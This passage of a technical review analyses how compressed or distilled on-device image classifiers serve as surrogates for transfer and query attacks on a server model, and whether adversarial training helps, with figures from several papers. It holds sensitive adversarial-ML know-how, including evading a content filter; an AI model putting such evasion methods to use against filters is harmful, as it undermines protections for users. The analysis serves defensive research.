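$$\frac{87.3-64.2}{87.3-45.8} \approx 0.56 .$$

The conversion is rough because the two experiments used different networks and attacks. Still, the two values are close to those Hong and colleagues measured for the distilled student (0.05) and the adversarially trained compact networks (0.61 and 0.62).

How the on-device model is made also matters more when the server model is robust. The RFRs in the table range from 0.45 to 1.00 with a standard server model and from 0.05 to 1.00 with a robust one. A general claim that robust server models do or do not protect against transfer attacks would therefore hide large differences between cases.

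### Adversarial training of both models

Hong and colleagues report that the RFR of the compact networks rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.6 when they used adversarial training, which would make hardening both models considerably worse than hardening neither. These figures are for FGSM only. Under PGD-10, the RFR fell from 0.72 to 0.61 for MobileNetV2 but rose from 0.45 to 0.62 for SqueezeNet, so the results for these two networks do not establish a general rise or fall.

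The PGD-10 figures are more relevant because the attacker can choose the attack. On a standard network, the loss often curves so much over FGSM's single step that the step poorly predicts where another network's loss is high. A surrogate that looks harmless under FGSM (0.1 to 0.2) can therefore be dangerous under PGD-10 (0.45 to 0.72). Once adversarial training has smoothed both models, one step should work nearly as well as ten, and the two attacks do give similar results in that case (0.5 to 0.6 for FGSM and about 0.6 for PGD-10). Much of the reported rise may thus come from FGSM having been a weak attack on the standard pair.

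In these rows, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet differ by 0.27 when everything has standard training, but by 0.01 when everything has adversarial training. With only two networks, this may be chance, but it would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a mildly robust surrogate's gradients are more similar to a mildly robust target's than a standard surrogate's are. If adversarial training pushes networks towards similar gradients, the choice of architecture should matter less.

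The experiment did not test a robust server model with a compact on-device model that has standard training. A provider with a robust server model would arguably most want to know about this combination, because it does not reduce the on-device model's accuracy. The distilled student and the converted figures from Mądry and colleagues suggest that its RFR would be well below 0.1. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides similar evidence from many more attacks. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial examples from defended surrogates did more damage to defended targets, on average, than examples from undefended surrogates did, while undefended surrogates worked better against undefended targets. The pattern held for each of three defended surrogates. On ImageNet, two attacks did better against a defended target with an undefended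 surrogate, but they were the weakest attacks in the comparison.

If that pattern holds for on-device models, a provider with a robust server model makes the server easier to attack by also adversarially training its compact on-device model. The provider might still have a reason to do so, since the on-device model is itself exposed to white-box attacks.

Publishing a standard compact model with a low RFR avoids giving attackers a good surrogate, but they do not have to use the published model. An attacker who expects a robust server model and has suitable data can adversarially train a surrogate instead. The 0.56 above comes from such a surrogate, an independently trained robust copy.

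### Adversarial training of the on-device model alone

Hong and colleagues prefer to leave the server model unchanged, which is possible when only the on-device model is adversarially trained. With a standard ResNet50 on the server, the adversarially trained on-device models had an RFR of 0.03 to 0.05 under FGSM and 0.22 to 0.42 under PGD-10. The P-RGF attack succeeded on 44% to 59% of images.

The paper compares these figures with an attacker who has the server model itself, which gives an RFR of 1 by definition. On that scale, adversarial training of the on-device model removes between 58% and 78% of the damage from a PGD-10 transfer attack. Part of this apparent protection comes from the on-device model having separate parameters and a different architecture, because a compact network trained from scratch is a worse surrogate than the server model even without adversarial training. Standard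 MobileNetV2 reached an RFR of 0.72 and standard SqueezeNet 0.45. The least protective adversarially trained model, at 0.42, was barely less useful to the attacker than the standard SqueezeNet.

Some benefit remains after this correction. The best adversarially trained model scored 0.22, about half SqueezeNet's score and less than a third of MobileNetV2's. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for strongly robust surrogates.

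Adversarial training is less effective against the query attack. The attack succeeds 28% of the time without a surrogate and 44% to 59% of the time with an adversarially trained on-device model, an increase of 16 to 31 points. This is much smaller than the 72-point increase from a quantised copy, but it is still a clear vulnerability increase as defined by the two security games. Because P-RGF can benefit from even a slightly aligned surrogate, adversarial training would have to make the gradients of the published model almost perpendicular to those of the server model to make the published model useless to such an attacker.

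The 28% baseline assumes that the attacker has no surrogate. An attacker with data like the provider's could train an ordinary MobileNetV2 as a surrogate. If it transferred as well as the provider's own standard MobileNetV2, it would be a better surrogate under PGD-10 than any of the adversarially trained on-device models, and the provider would have gained nothing against this attacker by hardening its published model. Access to similar data is a realistic assumption in the experiment, because CIFAR-10 is public, but less realistic for a company that filters explicit pictures using a private collection of labelled examples. The value of adversarially training the on-device model therefore depends a good deal on how hard it is for outsiders to train a comparable network.

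Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points, which affects everyone who uses the app. A filter that had been wrong on one picture in ten would be wrong on two or three. The loss was bigger than the average in Bunzel's survey, as one would expect of small networks.

Hong and colleagues also tried robust distillation, in which the student learns from its teacher with adversarial examples included in the training. The student had an RFR of 0.26, near the lower end of the range for the adversarially trained on-device models, but its accuracy was only 72%. Newer training methods would probably lose less accuracy. Instead of robust distillation, Hong and colleagues used similarity unpairing, which fine-tunes the on-device model to change the direction of its gradients without requiring it to be robust.

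All these figures come from basic attacks (plain FGSM, PGD-10 and P-RGF). Methods designed specifically for transfer have since become available. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, four such methods (Admix, VNI-FGSM, OPS and PGN) did the most damage to defended targets. An attacker who used one of them could do more damage with the same on-device model, so the low RFRs, including the distilled student's 0.05, should not be read as upper limits.

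### Publication and later tests

The figures above come from the December 2022 preprint. Hong and colleagues presented the paper at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in February 2023 (pages 271 to 290 of the proceedings, according to dblp's *SaTML 2023*). In April 2024, Hong's publication list linked to the paper and a talk but not to any code, so anyone repeating the tests would probably have to rebuild the models. No replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist.

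The nearest later test uses files instead of pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Magika, Google's open-source neural network for identifying file types, which Gmail uses to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. The paper examines whether Google could protect a private version of Magika from attacks crafted on the public one, and adversarial training was among the defences tested. Carlini is an author of both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

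Their method differs from ordinary adversarial training in that they attacked the public model, not the one they were training:

1. For each file in a batch, they computed the gradient of the public model's loss with respect to the file's bytes.
2. They picked the most influential bytes one at a time, tried replacement values, and kept whichever raised the public model's loss most, up to a budget of 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes.
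3. They added the altered file, with its correct type, to the batch alongside the unaltered files.
4. They trained the private model to classify both versions correctly.

The private model therefore learned from the examples that an attacker with the public model would craft, while the public model kept its standard training. This is close to the combination missing from the 2022 experiment, an adversarially trained server model and a normally trained published one, although here the two models share an architecture.

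The private model became more robust to attacks that changed few bytes, and larger training budgets extended the protection. But in every case, attacks that changed more bytes than the model had seen in training approached a 100% success rate. This is a serious weakness for files, because most common binary formats let an attacker alter more than a thousand bytes without breaking the file, and the changes don't have to escape human notice. A picture has to remain recognisable, which limits the attacker somewhat, but someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter has no particular reason to keep the changes within 8/255.

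Some of the protection within the budget may come from retraining the model rather than from adversarial training. A freshly trained private model has different parameters from the public one even if the developer changes only the random seed. In a separate test, Nasr and colleagues found that examples crafted on one such model fooled another 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with about 90% for a white-box attack. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require comparing a private model trained that way with a freshly trained private model that was not. The same question applies to the compact networks of Hong and colleagues, and it can be answered by looking at the standard versions.

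Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% with a training budget of ten bytes, and to below 90% with fifteen. Even the two-point drop triples the number of misidentified files, which matters for a mail service that handles many attachments. Nasr and colleagues also pointed out that a determined attacker could apply the same adversarial training to their own surrogates, and did not develop the defence further.

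## Relative and absolute protection in the direct experiment

Hong and colleagues judge robust server models by the RFR. Adversarial training shrinks the white-box loss in the RFR's denominator, so the RFR can stay at 1 even when the server classifies far more of the attacker's pictures correctly. Converting the RFR back into accuracy shows how many more pictures the server gets right.

### From RFR to accuracy

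Rearranging the definition gives the server's accuracy on the transferred examples:

$$A(S^o) = A(S) - \mathrm{RFR} \times W, \qquad W = A(S) - A(S^s).$$

Here $W$ is the white-box loss. For the standard ResNet50, Hong and colleagues list the accuracy drops from one run, in which white-box PGD-10 removed all 92 points. They give no white-box figure for the robust ResNet50, so the estimate here uses a comparable network. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) reports 79.2% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe as the robust server. The robust server in the direct experiment had 80.2% clean accuracy. If its accuracy under white-box attack was also 45.8%, $W$ was 80.2 − 45.8 = 34.4 points. Every accuracy under attack given below for a robust server is an estimate based on this assumption.

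For a robust server with a quantised on-device model, the RFR of 1.00 gives a server accuracy of 80.2 − 1.00 × 34.4 = 45.8%. With a distilled on-device model, the RFR of 0.05 gives 80.2 − 0.05 × 34.4 = 78.5%. The table shows the server's accuracy, in percent, after a PGD-10 transfer attack, calculated with the same formula for each placement of adversarial training. The last column is for an attacker who ignores the published model and trains a new ResNet50 in the same way as the server.

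| Adversarial training of | No attack | Quantised | Distilled ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | Attacker's own ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 92 | 0 | 28 | 26 | 31 |
| On-device model only | 92 | – | 68 | 72 | 31 |
| Server model only | 80 | 46 (est.) | 79 (est.) | not tested | 58 (est.) |
| Both models | 80 | 46 (est.) | not tested | 59 (est.) | 58 (est.) |

A quantised copy of a robust server is also robust, so its two entries are the same result. The dash marks an impossible combination, because a provider cannot harden a quantised copy of a standard server without retraining it. The 68 comes from the student that Hong and colleagues trained by robust distillation.

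In the quantised column, the RFR is 1.00 with and without adversarial training, so it does not show that the standard server gets every attacked picture wrong while the robust one gets nearly half of them right. The provider keeps all of the server's robust accuracy, which is the most it can hope for once the attacker has a near-copy of the model.

For SqueezeNet, adversarial training of both models cut the accuracy lost to the transfer attack by about half, from 41 points to an estimated 21, even though the RFR rose from 0.45 to 0.62, which looks like a worse outcome. Accuracy under attack rose only from 51% to about 59%, because the robust server model starts from a lower clean accuracy.

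Converting to absolute accuracy does not always favour the robust server. Under FGSM, the standard server lost 61 points of accuracy to the white-box attack and had an RFR of 0.21 with MobileNetV2, so it kept about 79% accuracy. The comparison ResNet50 has 51.5% accuracy under FGSM, and an RFR of 0.61 puts the robust pair at about 63%. The rise that Hong and colleagues report for compact networks under FGSM therefore also holds in absolute terms, but it matters little in practice because PGD-10 leaves the standard server at 26% accuracy.

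The number of attack steps is a minor source of uncertainty in the borrowed figure, because going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the comparison network's accuracy by only half a point. The training run is a bigger one. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) reports that a MobileNetV2 with the same kind of training had 77.0% clean accuracy and 48.0% under 20-step PGD, a loss of 29 points. In the other direction, the query attack P-RGF fooled the robust server on 64% of images when the surrogate was the server model itself, so at most 36% of images can have survived, ten points fewer than the estimate assumes. Either this server was less robust than the comparison network or P-RGF was a stronger attack here than PGD.

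If $W$ is between 29 and 44 points, the robust server keeps 36% to 51% against its quantised copy, 53% to 63% against an adversarially trained MobileNetV2, and 78% or 79% against its distilled student. The first two ranges are wide, but both are well above the standard server's 0% and 26%. For SqueezeNet, the low estimate of 53% is barely above the standard server's 51%, so the gain is doubtful.

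Hong and colleagues repeated the transfer test on one other robust server, RobNet, whose architecture came from an automated search for robust networks. Its quantised copy also had an RFR of 1.00, and its pruned copy had an RFR of 0.84. The versions of RobNet in *When NAS Meets Robustness* keep 48% to 53% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so the server would probably still classify about half the pictures correctly when the attacks are made using its quantised copy.

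### The vulnerability increase under query attacks

The fooling rate is already a share of attacks, so it needs no conversion. The vulnerability increase defined by the two security games is the fooling rate with the published model minus the rate without a surrogate. Without a surrogate, P-RGF fooled the standard server on 28% of images and the robust server on 23%.

| Adversarial training of | Quantised | Distilled ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
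|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 100 − 28 = 72 | 85 − 28 = 57 | 87 − 28 = 59 |
| On-device model only | – | 44 − 28 = 16 | 44 − 28 = 16 |
| Server model only | 64 − 23 = 41 | 25 − 23 = 2 | not tested |
| Both models | 64 − 23 = 41 | not tested | 47 − 23 = 24 |

On these figures, adversarially training the server cuts the increase from every type of on-device model, by 31 points for a quantised copy and by 55 for a distilled student. The student still adds 2 points, which is only slightly more than the variation between runs. A pruned copy was as useful as a quantised one against the standard server, where it added 72 points, but it adds 30 against the robust server.

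Hong and colleagues acknowledge this drop and offer two possible explanations. Robust training may really help, or P-RGF may be too weak to show the damage, in which case answering the question would require stronger query attacks.

Hong and colleagues also do not say whether the fooling rate counts pictures that the server misclassifies before the attack begins. The average query counts suggest that it does, if each failed attack enters the average as 4,000 queries. Against the robust server without a surrogate, the 77% of attacks that failed would then contribute 3,080 queries to the average of about 3,106. The other 26 would come from the 23% that succeeded, which works out to about 110 queries per success. The same calculation gives about 600 for the standard server. A robust server should not be five times easier to fool, and rounding in the published rates is too small to explain the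 difference. Most of the successes on the robust server may have taken no queries, because it already misclassified about 20% of the pictures, and this would explain the low figure.

On that reading, the attack without a surrogate caused new errors on about 19% of images for the standard server and 3% for the robust one. The vulnerability increase is unaffected, since the errors on clean images cancel in the subtraction. If the fooling rate instead covers only images that the server first classified correctly, each increase must be multiplied by the server's clean accuracy. For a quantised copy, the increase would fall from 72 to about 66 points for the standard server and from 41 to about 33 for the robust one, so the robust server would keep its advantage.

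### A stronger query attack would change the increase

The 28% baseline looks low. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tests RGF, the version of P-RGF that uses only random directions, on four standard CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. RGF fooled them on 94% to 99% of images within 10,000 queries. Half of the successful attacks needed fewer than about 670 queries, so a limit of 4,000 would probably have left the rate far above 28%. Square Attack, a random search that uses neither gradients nor a surrogate, fooled the networks on practically every image, with an average of 126 to 403 queries. The networks were different and the test used only images that a reference network classified correctly, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

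If an attacker without a surrogate can already fool the standard server nearly every time, publishing a quantised copy adds almost nothing to the success rate, and the 72-point increase mostly disappears. The copy would still save the attacker many queries, since it lowers the average to 14, and that could matter a lot for a service that bans suspicious accounts.

A stronger attack would probably also raise the robust server's 23% baseline, which would shrink its 41-point increase in vulnerability. But an attack within the budget could not push that server below its worst-case robust accuracy. The two servers would then differ in remaining accuracy rather than in vulnerability increase. A standard server would keep almost no accuracy, while the robust server might keep about 36% to 46% if measured robustness is a fair guide.

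P-RGF also succeeded less often against defended targets in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. It fooled standard ImageNet networks at least 98% of the time, but against three defences (JPEG compression, random changes to the input, and a network that removes noise) it succeeded on only 51% to 61% of images. When they restricted the random probes to coarse blocks of pixels, which are more likely to resemble useful perturbations, success rose to between 81% and 90%. None of the three defences is adversarial training, and these attacks had a Euclidean budget. Still, the result suggests that a low fooling rate for plain P-RGF is weak evidence of safety, especially the distilled student's 2 points.

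A smaller uncertainty is whether P-RGF had the same type of perturbation budget as the transfer attacks. The methods section of Hong and colleagues limits changes to each pixel value to 8/255 in the experiments, but the results table gives that norm only for the transfer attacks, and the appendix describes P-RGF without giving a norm. If P-RGF used a Euclidean budget, its 64% success against the robust server would be little evidence of how robust the server is at 8/255, and the pessimistic end of the accuracy estimates would no longer be needed.

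### The attacker's best surrogate

If the provider adversarially trains only the on-device model, attacks using the published MobileNetV2 leave the standard server with 72% accuracy. An attacker can do better by training a standard ResNet50 instead, which gets an RFR of 0.66 and leaves 31% accuracy. Adversarially training the on-device model cannot change that result, because the server is still the same standard network. The server's real accuracy under attack is therefore 31%, compared with 26% if the provider had published a standard MobileNetV2.

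Even this five-point gain is uncertain, because the RFR of the new ResNet50 varied by 0.11 between runs, or about ten points of accuracy. In the only run with listed accuracy drops, attacks made with the new ResNet50 lowered the server's accuracy from 92% to 13%, an RFR of 0.86. Attacks made with MobileNetV2 lowered it by 67 points. The published standard model was therefore already less useful for attacks than a model the attacker could train, and hardening it would have achieved nothing against such an attacker.

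The results for query attacks are similar. P-RGF succeeded on 82% of images with the attacker's own ResNet50, 87% with the standard MobileNetV2 and 44% with the adversarially trained one. Adversarially training the on-device model therefore lowers the attacker's best available success rate only from 87% to 82%, because the attacker can use the ResNet50 instead.

Compared with a quantised copy, which leaves 0%, a hardened MobileNetV2 is still a large improvement, but a standard MobileNetV2 achieves most of it.

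Adversarial training of the server also limits an attacker who trains their own surrogate. The best surrogate against such a server is an independently trained robust ResNet50, with an RFR of 0.65 and a P-RGF success rate of 49%. The server would keep an estimated 58% accuracy, or between 51% and 61% over the range of white-box losses used above. *When NAS Meets Robustness* provides a check on this estimate. It attacked each adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 100-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy of the same network, and the networks kept between 54% and 63% accuracy.

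With the distilled student, the server therefore keeps its 79% only against an attacker who relies on the published model. An attacker who can adversarially train a ResNet50 brings the server down to 58%, about the same as when the provider publishes an adversarially trained MobileNetV2. Hardening the compact model as well as the server gives no extra protection against this attacker and helps only attackers who cannot train their own surrogate. Keeping the training set private might not prevent them from training one for long, since they can use the published model to label pictures they collect.

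The placement of adversarial training also affects accuracy when nobody is attacking. Adversarially training the server lowers its clean accuracy by about 12 points, but app users lose almost no accuracy. The student distilled from the robust server had 87.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.9% for one distilled from the standard server. Adversarially training the phone's MobileNetV2 lowers its clean accuracy by about 10 points, whichever server it is paired with.

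Whether the robust server is worth its 12-point loss of accuracy on ordinary uploads depends on how many uploads are attacks. Against an attacker who can train surrogates, the standard server with a hardened on-device model keeps 31% accuracy and the robust server keeps 58%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust server is the better choice once about 30% of uploads are attacks. For a provider that insists on publishing a quantised copy, the accuracies are 0% and 46%, and the threshold is about 20%. Few services see attacks on that scale, but if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the thresholds drop to about 4% and 2.5%.

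These calculations all use CIFAR-10 results, because Hong and colleagues did not test a robust server on ImageNet. Their ImageNet results for standard servers suggest that hardening only the on-device model would be even less useful there. A newly trained ResNet50 had an RFR of 0.74 against the ImageNet server and gave P-RGF a success rate of 87%, compared with 0.35 and 57% for a standard MobileNetV2. An attacker able to train the larger ResNet50 would therefore have had no use for the published MobileNetV2, even if it were undefended.

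## How compression and distillation carry robustness and transfer from one model to another

Adversarial training of the server model hardens the on-device model only if the server's robustness survives the conversion. Separately, the on-device model's usefulness for attacking the server depends on whether it keeps the server's gradient directions. Quantisation and pruning start from the server's parameters and usually preserve much of both the robustness and the gradient directions. Distillation trains a student model to match only the server's outputs, so the student may inherit neither.

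### Quantised copies

Most controlled studies of compression and transfer date from 2018 to 2023 and use small images and networks with standard training. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial examples transferred between full-precision and quantised networks, but the transfer rate was highly sensitive to the quantised network's integer precision.

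Coarse quantisation can make a network look more robust than it is. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, with zero slope on each step and no defined slope at the jumps, so an attacker who follows the gradient learns little. This effect is called gradient masking. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, saw signs of it in 18-layer networks quantised to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They attacked with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can be added to any image. On CIFAR-10, patterns crafted on a quantised network fooled that network about 54% to 63% of the time. Patterns from the full-precision network or its pruned versions fooled it at least 67% of the time, whereas a truly robust network would have resisted both kinds.

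Patterns crafted on the quantised networks also did limited damage to the full-precision one. This does not protect the provider, because an attacker who has the quantised parameters can treat them as ordinary numbers, leave out the rounding of intermediate values and attack the resulting smooth network. An 8-bit model is also far less jagged, since it has 256 levels where a 2-bit model has four. The 8-bit copies in the direct experiment were perfect surrogates under PGD-10.

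Two papers compare 8-bit and full-precision networks as targets and report different effects. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) reports that PGD examples from a separate surrogate cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2% at full precision and from 85.3% to 38.0% at 8 bits. These similar drops would be expected if the two versions share their gradient directions, and they fit the finding in *AERIAL* that 8-bit quantisation barely changes input gradients. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), however, the attack success rate against Swin-S, an image-classification transformer, fell from about 92% at 32 bits to 62% at 8 bits.

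The attack in that case was an adversarial patch, which can change a small region of the picture by any amount. Quantisation after training fixes the range of values a network can represent, usually based on ordinary images, so it may cut off the extreme values that a patch produces. A perturbation of 8/255 should produce fewer of these values, so for small-budget attacks a provider should still assume that an 8-bit copy keeps the server model's gradient directions.

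None of these studies quantised an adversarially trained network and measured the remaining robustness, although an 8-bit copy should keep most of it because its parameters are nearly the same. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, notes contradictory results on whether compression helps or harms robustness. Gradient masking could explain some of the disagreement, because a study that attacks a compressed network only through that network's own gradients will overstate its robustness.

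### Pruned copies

Zhao and colleagues report in the published version of their study that adversarial examples also transfer between full and pruned networks, and only slightly less at high sparsity. In the 2018 version, they add that examples made on heavily pruned networks still work on the uncompressed ones, which is the direction that matters when a pruned model is released.

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tested the opposite direction, from full to compressed models, in more detail. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with standard training, then removed between 10% and 50% of the filters, retraining briefly after each step. They crafted adversarial examples on each full network with seven attacks and tested them on its pruned versions. The PGD examples were about as effective against the pruned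 versions of ResNet50 and VGG19 as against the full networks. Accuracy under attack was 7.8% for the full ResNet50 and 7.1% to 8.3% for its pruned versions, and 7.7% for the full VGG19 and 7.3% to 8.3% for its pruned versions.

One pruning criterion gave odder results. With a tenth of the filters removed, a MobileNet and a DenseNet had about 18% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7% for the full networks, but with a fifth removed they were back at 5% and 7%. Pruning itself is unlikely to protect at 10% and stop at 20%, so the cause is more likely something particular to those two models. If the pruned and full networks share most of their gradient directions, attacks should transfer similarly well from the pruned network to the full one, although Vora and colleagues did not test this.

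Matachana and colleagues tested transfer between pruned and full models, using universal perturbations and two kinds of pruning. In post-training pruning, they removed 30% of the activations in one block of a finished network and then fine-tuned it. Perturbations crafted on this pruned network harmed the full network as much as those crafted on the full network itself. In soft filter pruning, they removed filters repeatedly during training. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from the resulting network were only about half as harmful to the full network. The paper's summary describes transfer between pruned and full models as limited, but this applies only to soft filter pruning.

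Even there, pruning may not be the cause. Soft filter pruning shapes the features while the network is still learning them, so the result is more like a separately trained network than a copy with filters removed. Its clean accuracy was also much lower, 79.5% against 94.0%. The experiment didn't include a second full network trained from a different random seed, which would have shown how much retraining alone reduces transfer.

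Universal perturbations also measure something different from image-specific attacks. An image-specific attack follows the surrogate's gradient at one picture. A universal attack has to raise the loss on many pictures $x_i$ at once, so to first order its perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i \nabla L_o(x_i)\Big).$$

Differences between pictures largely cancel in the sum, leaving only weaknesses common to the whole dataset. Two networks can differ in those common weaknesses and still have fairly well-aligned gradients at a particular picture. Weak universal transfer is therefore poor evidence that a pruned model is safe to publish. Someone trying to get one banned photograph past a filter has that photograph and will use an image-specific attack.

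Matachana and colleagues suggest installing differently compressed versions of a model on different devices, so that no single pattern defeats them all. This makes sense when attackers target the devices, but when they target the server, each extra version gives them another surrogate to use alone or in combination.

Pruning is less certain than quantisation to preserve the server's robustness. Ordinary pruning removes the smallest weights or filters, which may not be the ones that matter least under attack. Vora and colleagues list several pruning methods designed for adversarially trained networks, including one that ranks filters by how much they contribute to robustness. A provider that prunes a robust server by weight size alone should measure the robustness of the pruned model.

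### Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher

An ordinary student learns from clean images, with a loss of the form

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x), T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t(x), y\big).$$

$T^t$ and $S^t$ are the teacher's and student's output probabilities, softened by a temperature $t$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are, and $\ell$ is the usual loss on the correct label $y$. Both terms constrain the student only on the training images. The student may agree with its teacher on all of them and still change its answer when an image is altered slightly.

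Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, measured how much robustness survives distillation. They distilled adversarially trained teachers into a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and attacked teachers and students directly with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

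| Robust teacher | Weight on teacher's outputs (α) | Teacher, clean / robust | Student, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.00 | 76.5 / 44.5 | 76.9 / 38.2 |
| ResNet18 | 0.99 | 76.5 / 44.5 | 82.9 / 28.4 |
| ResNet18 | 0.95 | 76.5 / 44.5 | 91.6 / 9.7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.50 | 76.5 / 44.5 | 92.1 / 2.7 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 1.00 | 84.9 / 56.6 | 85.6 / 21.7 |
| WideResNet | 1.00 | 84.4 / 45.8 | 92.5 / 5.5 |

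With the ResNet18 teacher and no label term, the student kept most of the robustness despite training only on clean images. Adding a small label term removed most of that robustness and raised clean accuracy by about 15 points. This is probably because some patterns in the images predict the label well but flip under a small perturbation. Adversarial training discourages the teacher from using these patterns, but a student trained only on clean images gains accuracy from them and isn't penalized for using them.

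The WideResNet student did the same without any label term, perhaps because its large teacher's outputs on the training images were so confident that they almost matched the labels. Showing the student more of the teacher's behaviour helps. For one student, randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised robust accuracy from 32% to 38%.

In these CIFAR-10 results, the further a student's clean accuracy rose above its robust teacher's, the less robustness the student had kept. This gives the provider a warning sign that is easy to check, but low clean accuracy doesn't show that a student is robust. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a student of a robust WideResNet had only 25.5% clean accuracy and 1.3% robust accuracy.

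A student that loses its teacher's robustness may also be a worse surrogate for attacking the teacher, though this hypothesis has not been established. An attack on such a student would use its perturbation budget on fragile patterns that have little effect on the teacher. In the direct experiment, the distilled student had a low RFR and much higher clean accuracy than its robust teacher, and both results are consistent with the hypothesis. Goldblum and colleagues did not use their students to attack the teachers. Doing so with a series of students trained at different values of $\alpha$ would test the hypothesis directly.

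In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet18 students on adversarial examples with guidance from robust teachers, then checked how each teacher responded to examples crafted on its student. They count an example as transferable if the teacher's output on it is at least as close to the teacher's output under a direct attack as to the teacher's output on the clean image.

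For two teachers, 98% and 68% of examples were transferable, and their students had 52% and 51% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. For two others, 20% and 15% of examples were transferable, and the students had 44% and 41% accuracy. The same pattern appeared with a single teacher. When Lee and Chung gave more weight to examples the teacher was uncertain about, the transferable share rose from 20% to 33% and the student's robust accuracy rose from about 44% to 50%.

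Adversarial examples made on more robust students thus shifted their teachers' outputs more, as the hypothesis predicts. But Lee and Chung argue that the causation runs the other way, with poor transfer preventing the student from learning robustness. They also measured transfer on training images, using shifts in the teacher's output rather than its mistakes, and all their students had adversarial training. The result makes the hypothesis more plausible for ordinary distillation but does not test it there.

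### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues changed one part of the loss to make students reliably robust. The student sees an attacked image, while its target is still the teacher's output on the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t_\theta(x+\delta_\theta), T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t_\theta(x), y\big)\Big].$$

As in adversarial training, PGD computes $\delta_\theta$ to raise the student's own loss. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's output on each clean image throughout that image's neighbourhood.

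A MobileNetV2 distilled from the TRADES WideResNet reached 82.6% clean and 50.4% robust accuracy, compared with 80.5% and 46.9% after plain adversarial training. A MobileNetV2 distilled from the ResNet18 reached 50.2% robust accuracy, higher than the ResNet18's own 44.5%.

Robust distillation does not require a robust teacher. Students of two teachers with standard training reached 44.6% and 42.5% robust accuracy by the same method. Most of the robustness must therefore come from the attacks on the student during training, with a robust teacher adding roughly six to eight points. A provider can thus harden its published model through robust distillation without changing its server model. This takes more computation, with training lasting 41 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5 for ordinary distillation. A faster variant also took 5 hours but reached only 37% robust accuracy.

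Results with later teachers have been less favourable. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) repeated the method with a WideResNet that keeps 63% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their ResNet18 student kept 40.8%, no better than with plain adversarial training. They trace such failures to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student memorises noise to match it, and this eventually overwhelms what it has learned. The most robust server model available may therefore be a poor teacher for the phone's model.

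Like adversarial training of a compact on-device model, robust distillation may also give attackers a better surrogate for a robust server.

### Related models that attack one another

A similar case arises in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. Each client ends up with parameters that it could use to attack the others. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) simulated 40 clients with MobileNetV2 networks in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. In an internal attack, one client crafts examples on its own model to fool another client's model, whereas an external attacker trains a separate model to craft them. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD with a Euclidean budget of 4.5.

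| Clients' models | No attack | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, standard training | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Personalised, standard training | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Identical, adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Personalised, adversarial training | 66 | 48 | 62 |

Identical models correspond to a server with a near-copy on the phone. Adversarial training raised their accuracy under internal attack from 0% to 30%, still well below the 77% under external attack. Personalised models, which the clients train together but fit to their own data, are closer to a derived model with altered parameters. Combining personalisation with adversarial training gave the best result against internal attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 27 points.

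The 77% probably overstates robustness, because the external attacker's model had standard training, and robust networks resist adversarial examples from standard surrogates especially well. Adversarial training did not noticeably align the personalised models' gradients with one another. Their average misalignment rose from 0.78 to 0.85, which is much less than the variation between clients.

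## Large comparisons of robust and standard surrogates

The external attacker in the federated experiment had only a standard surrogate. With a robust one, it would probably have done more damage to the robust models. Mądry and colleagues saw such a difference on their robust CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and later studies compared robust and standard surrogates across many architectures. The later studies all found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets, but their results for standard targets conflict. This matters to a provider that wants to harden only its on-device model, because its server model would still be a standard target.

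### Slightly robust surrogates

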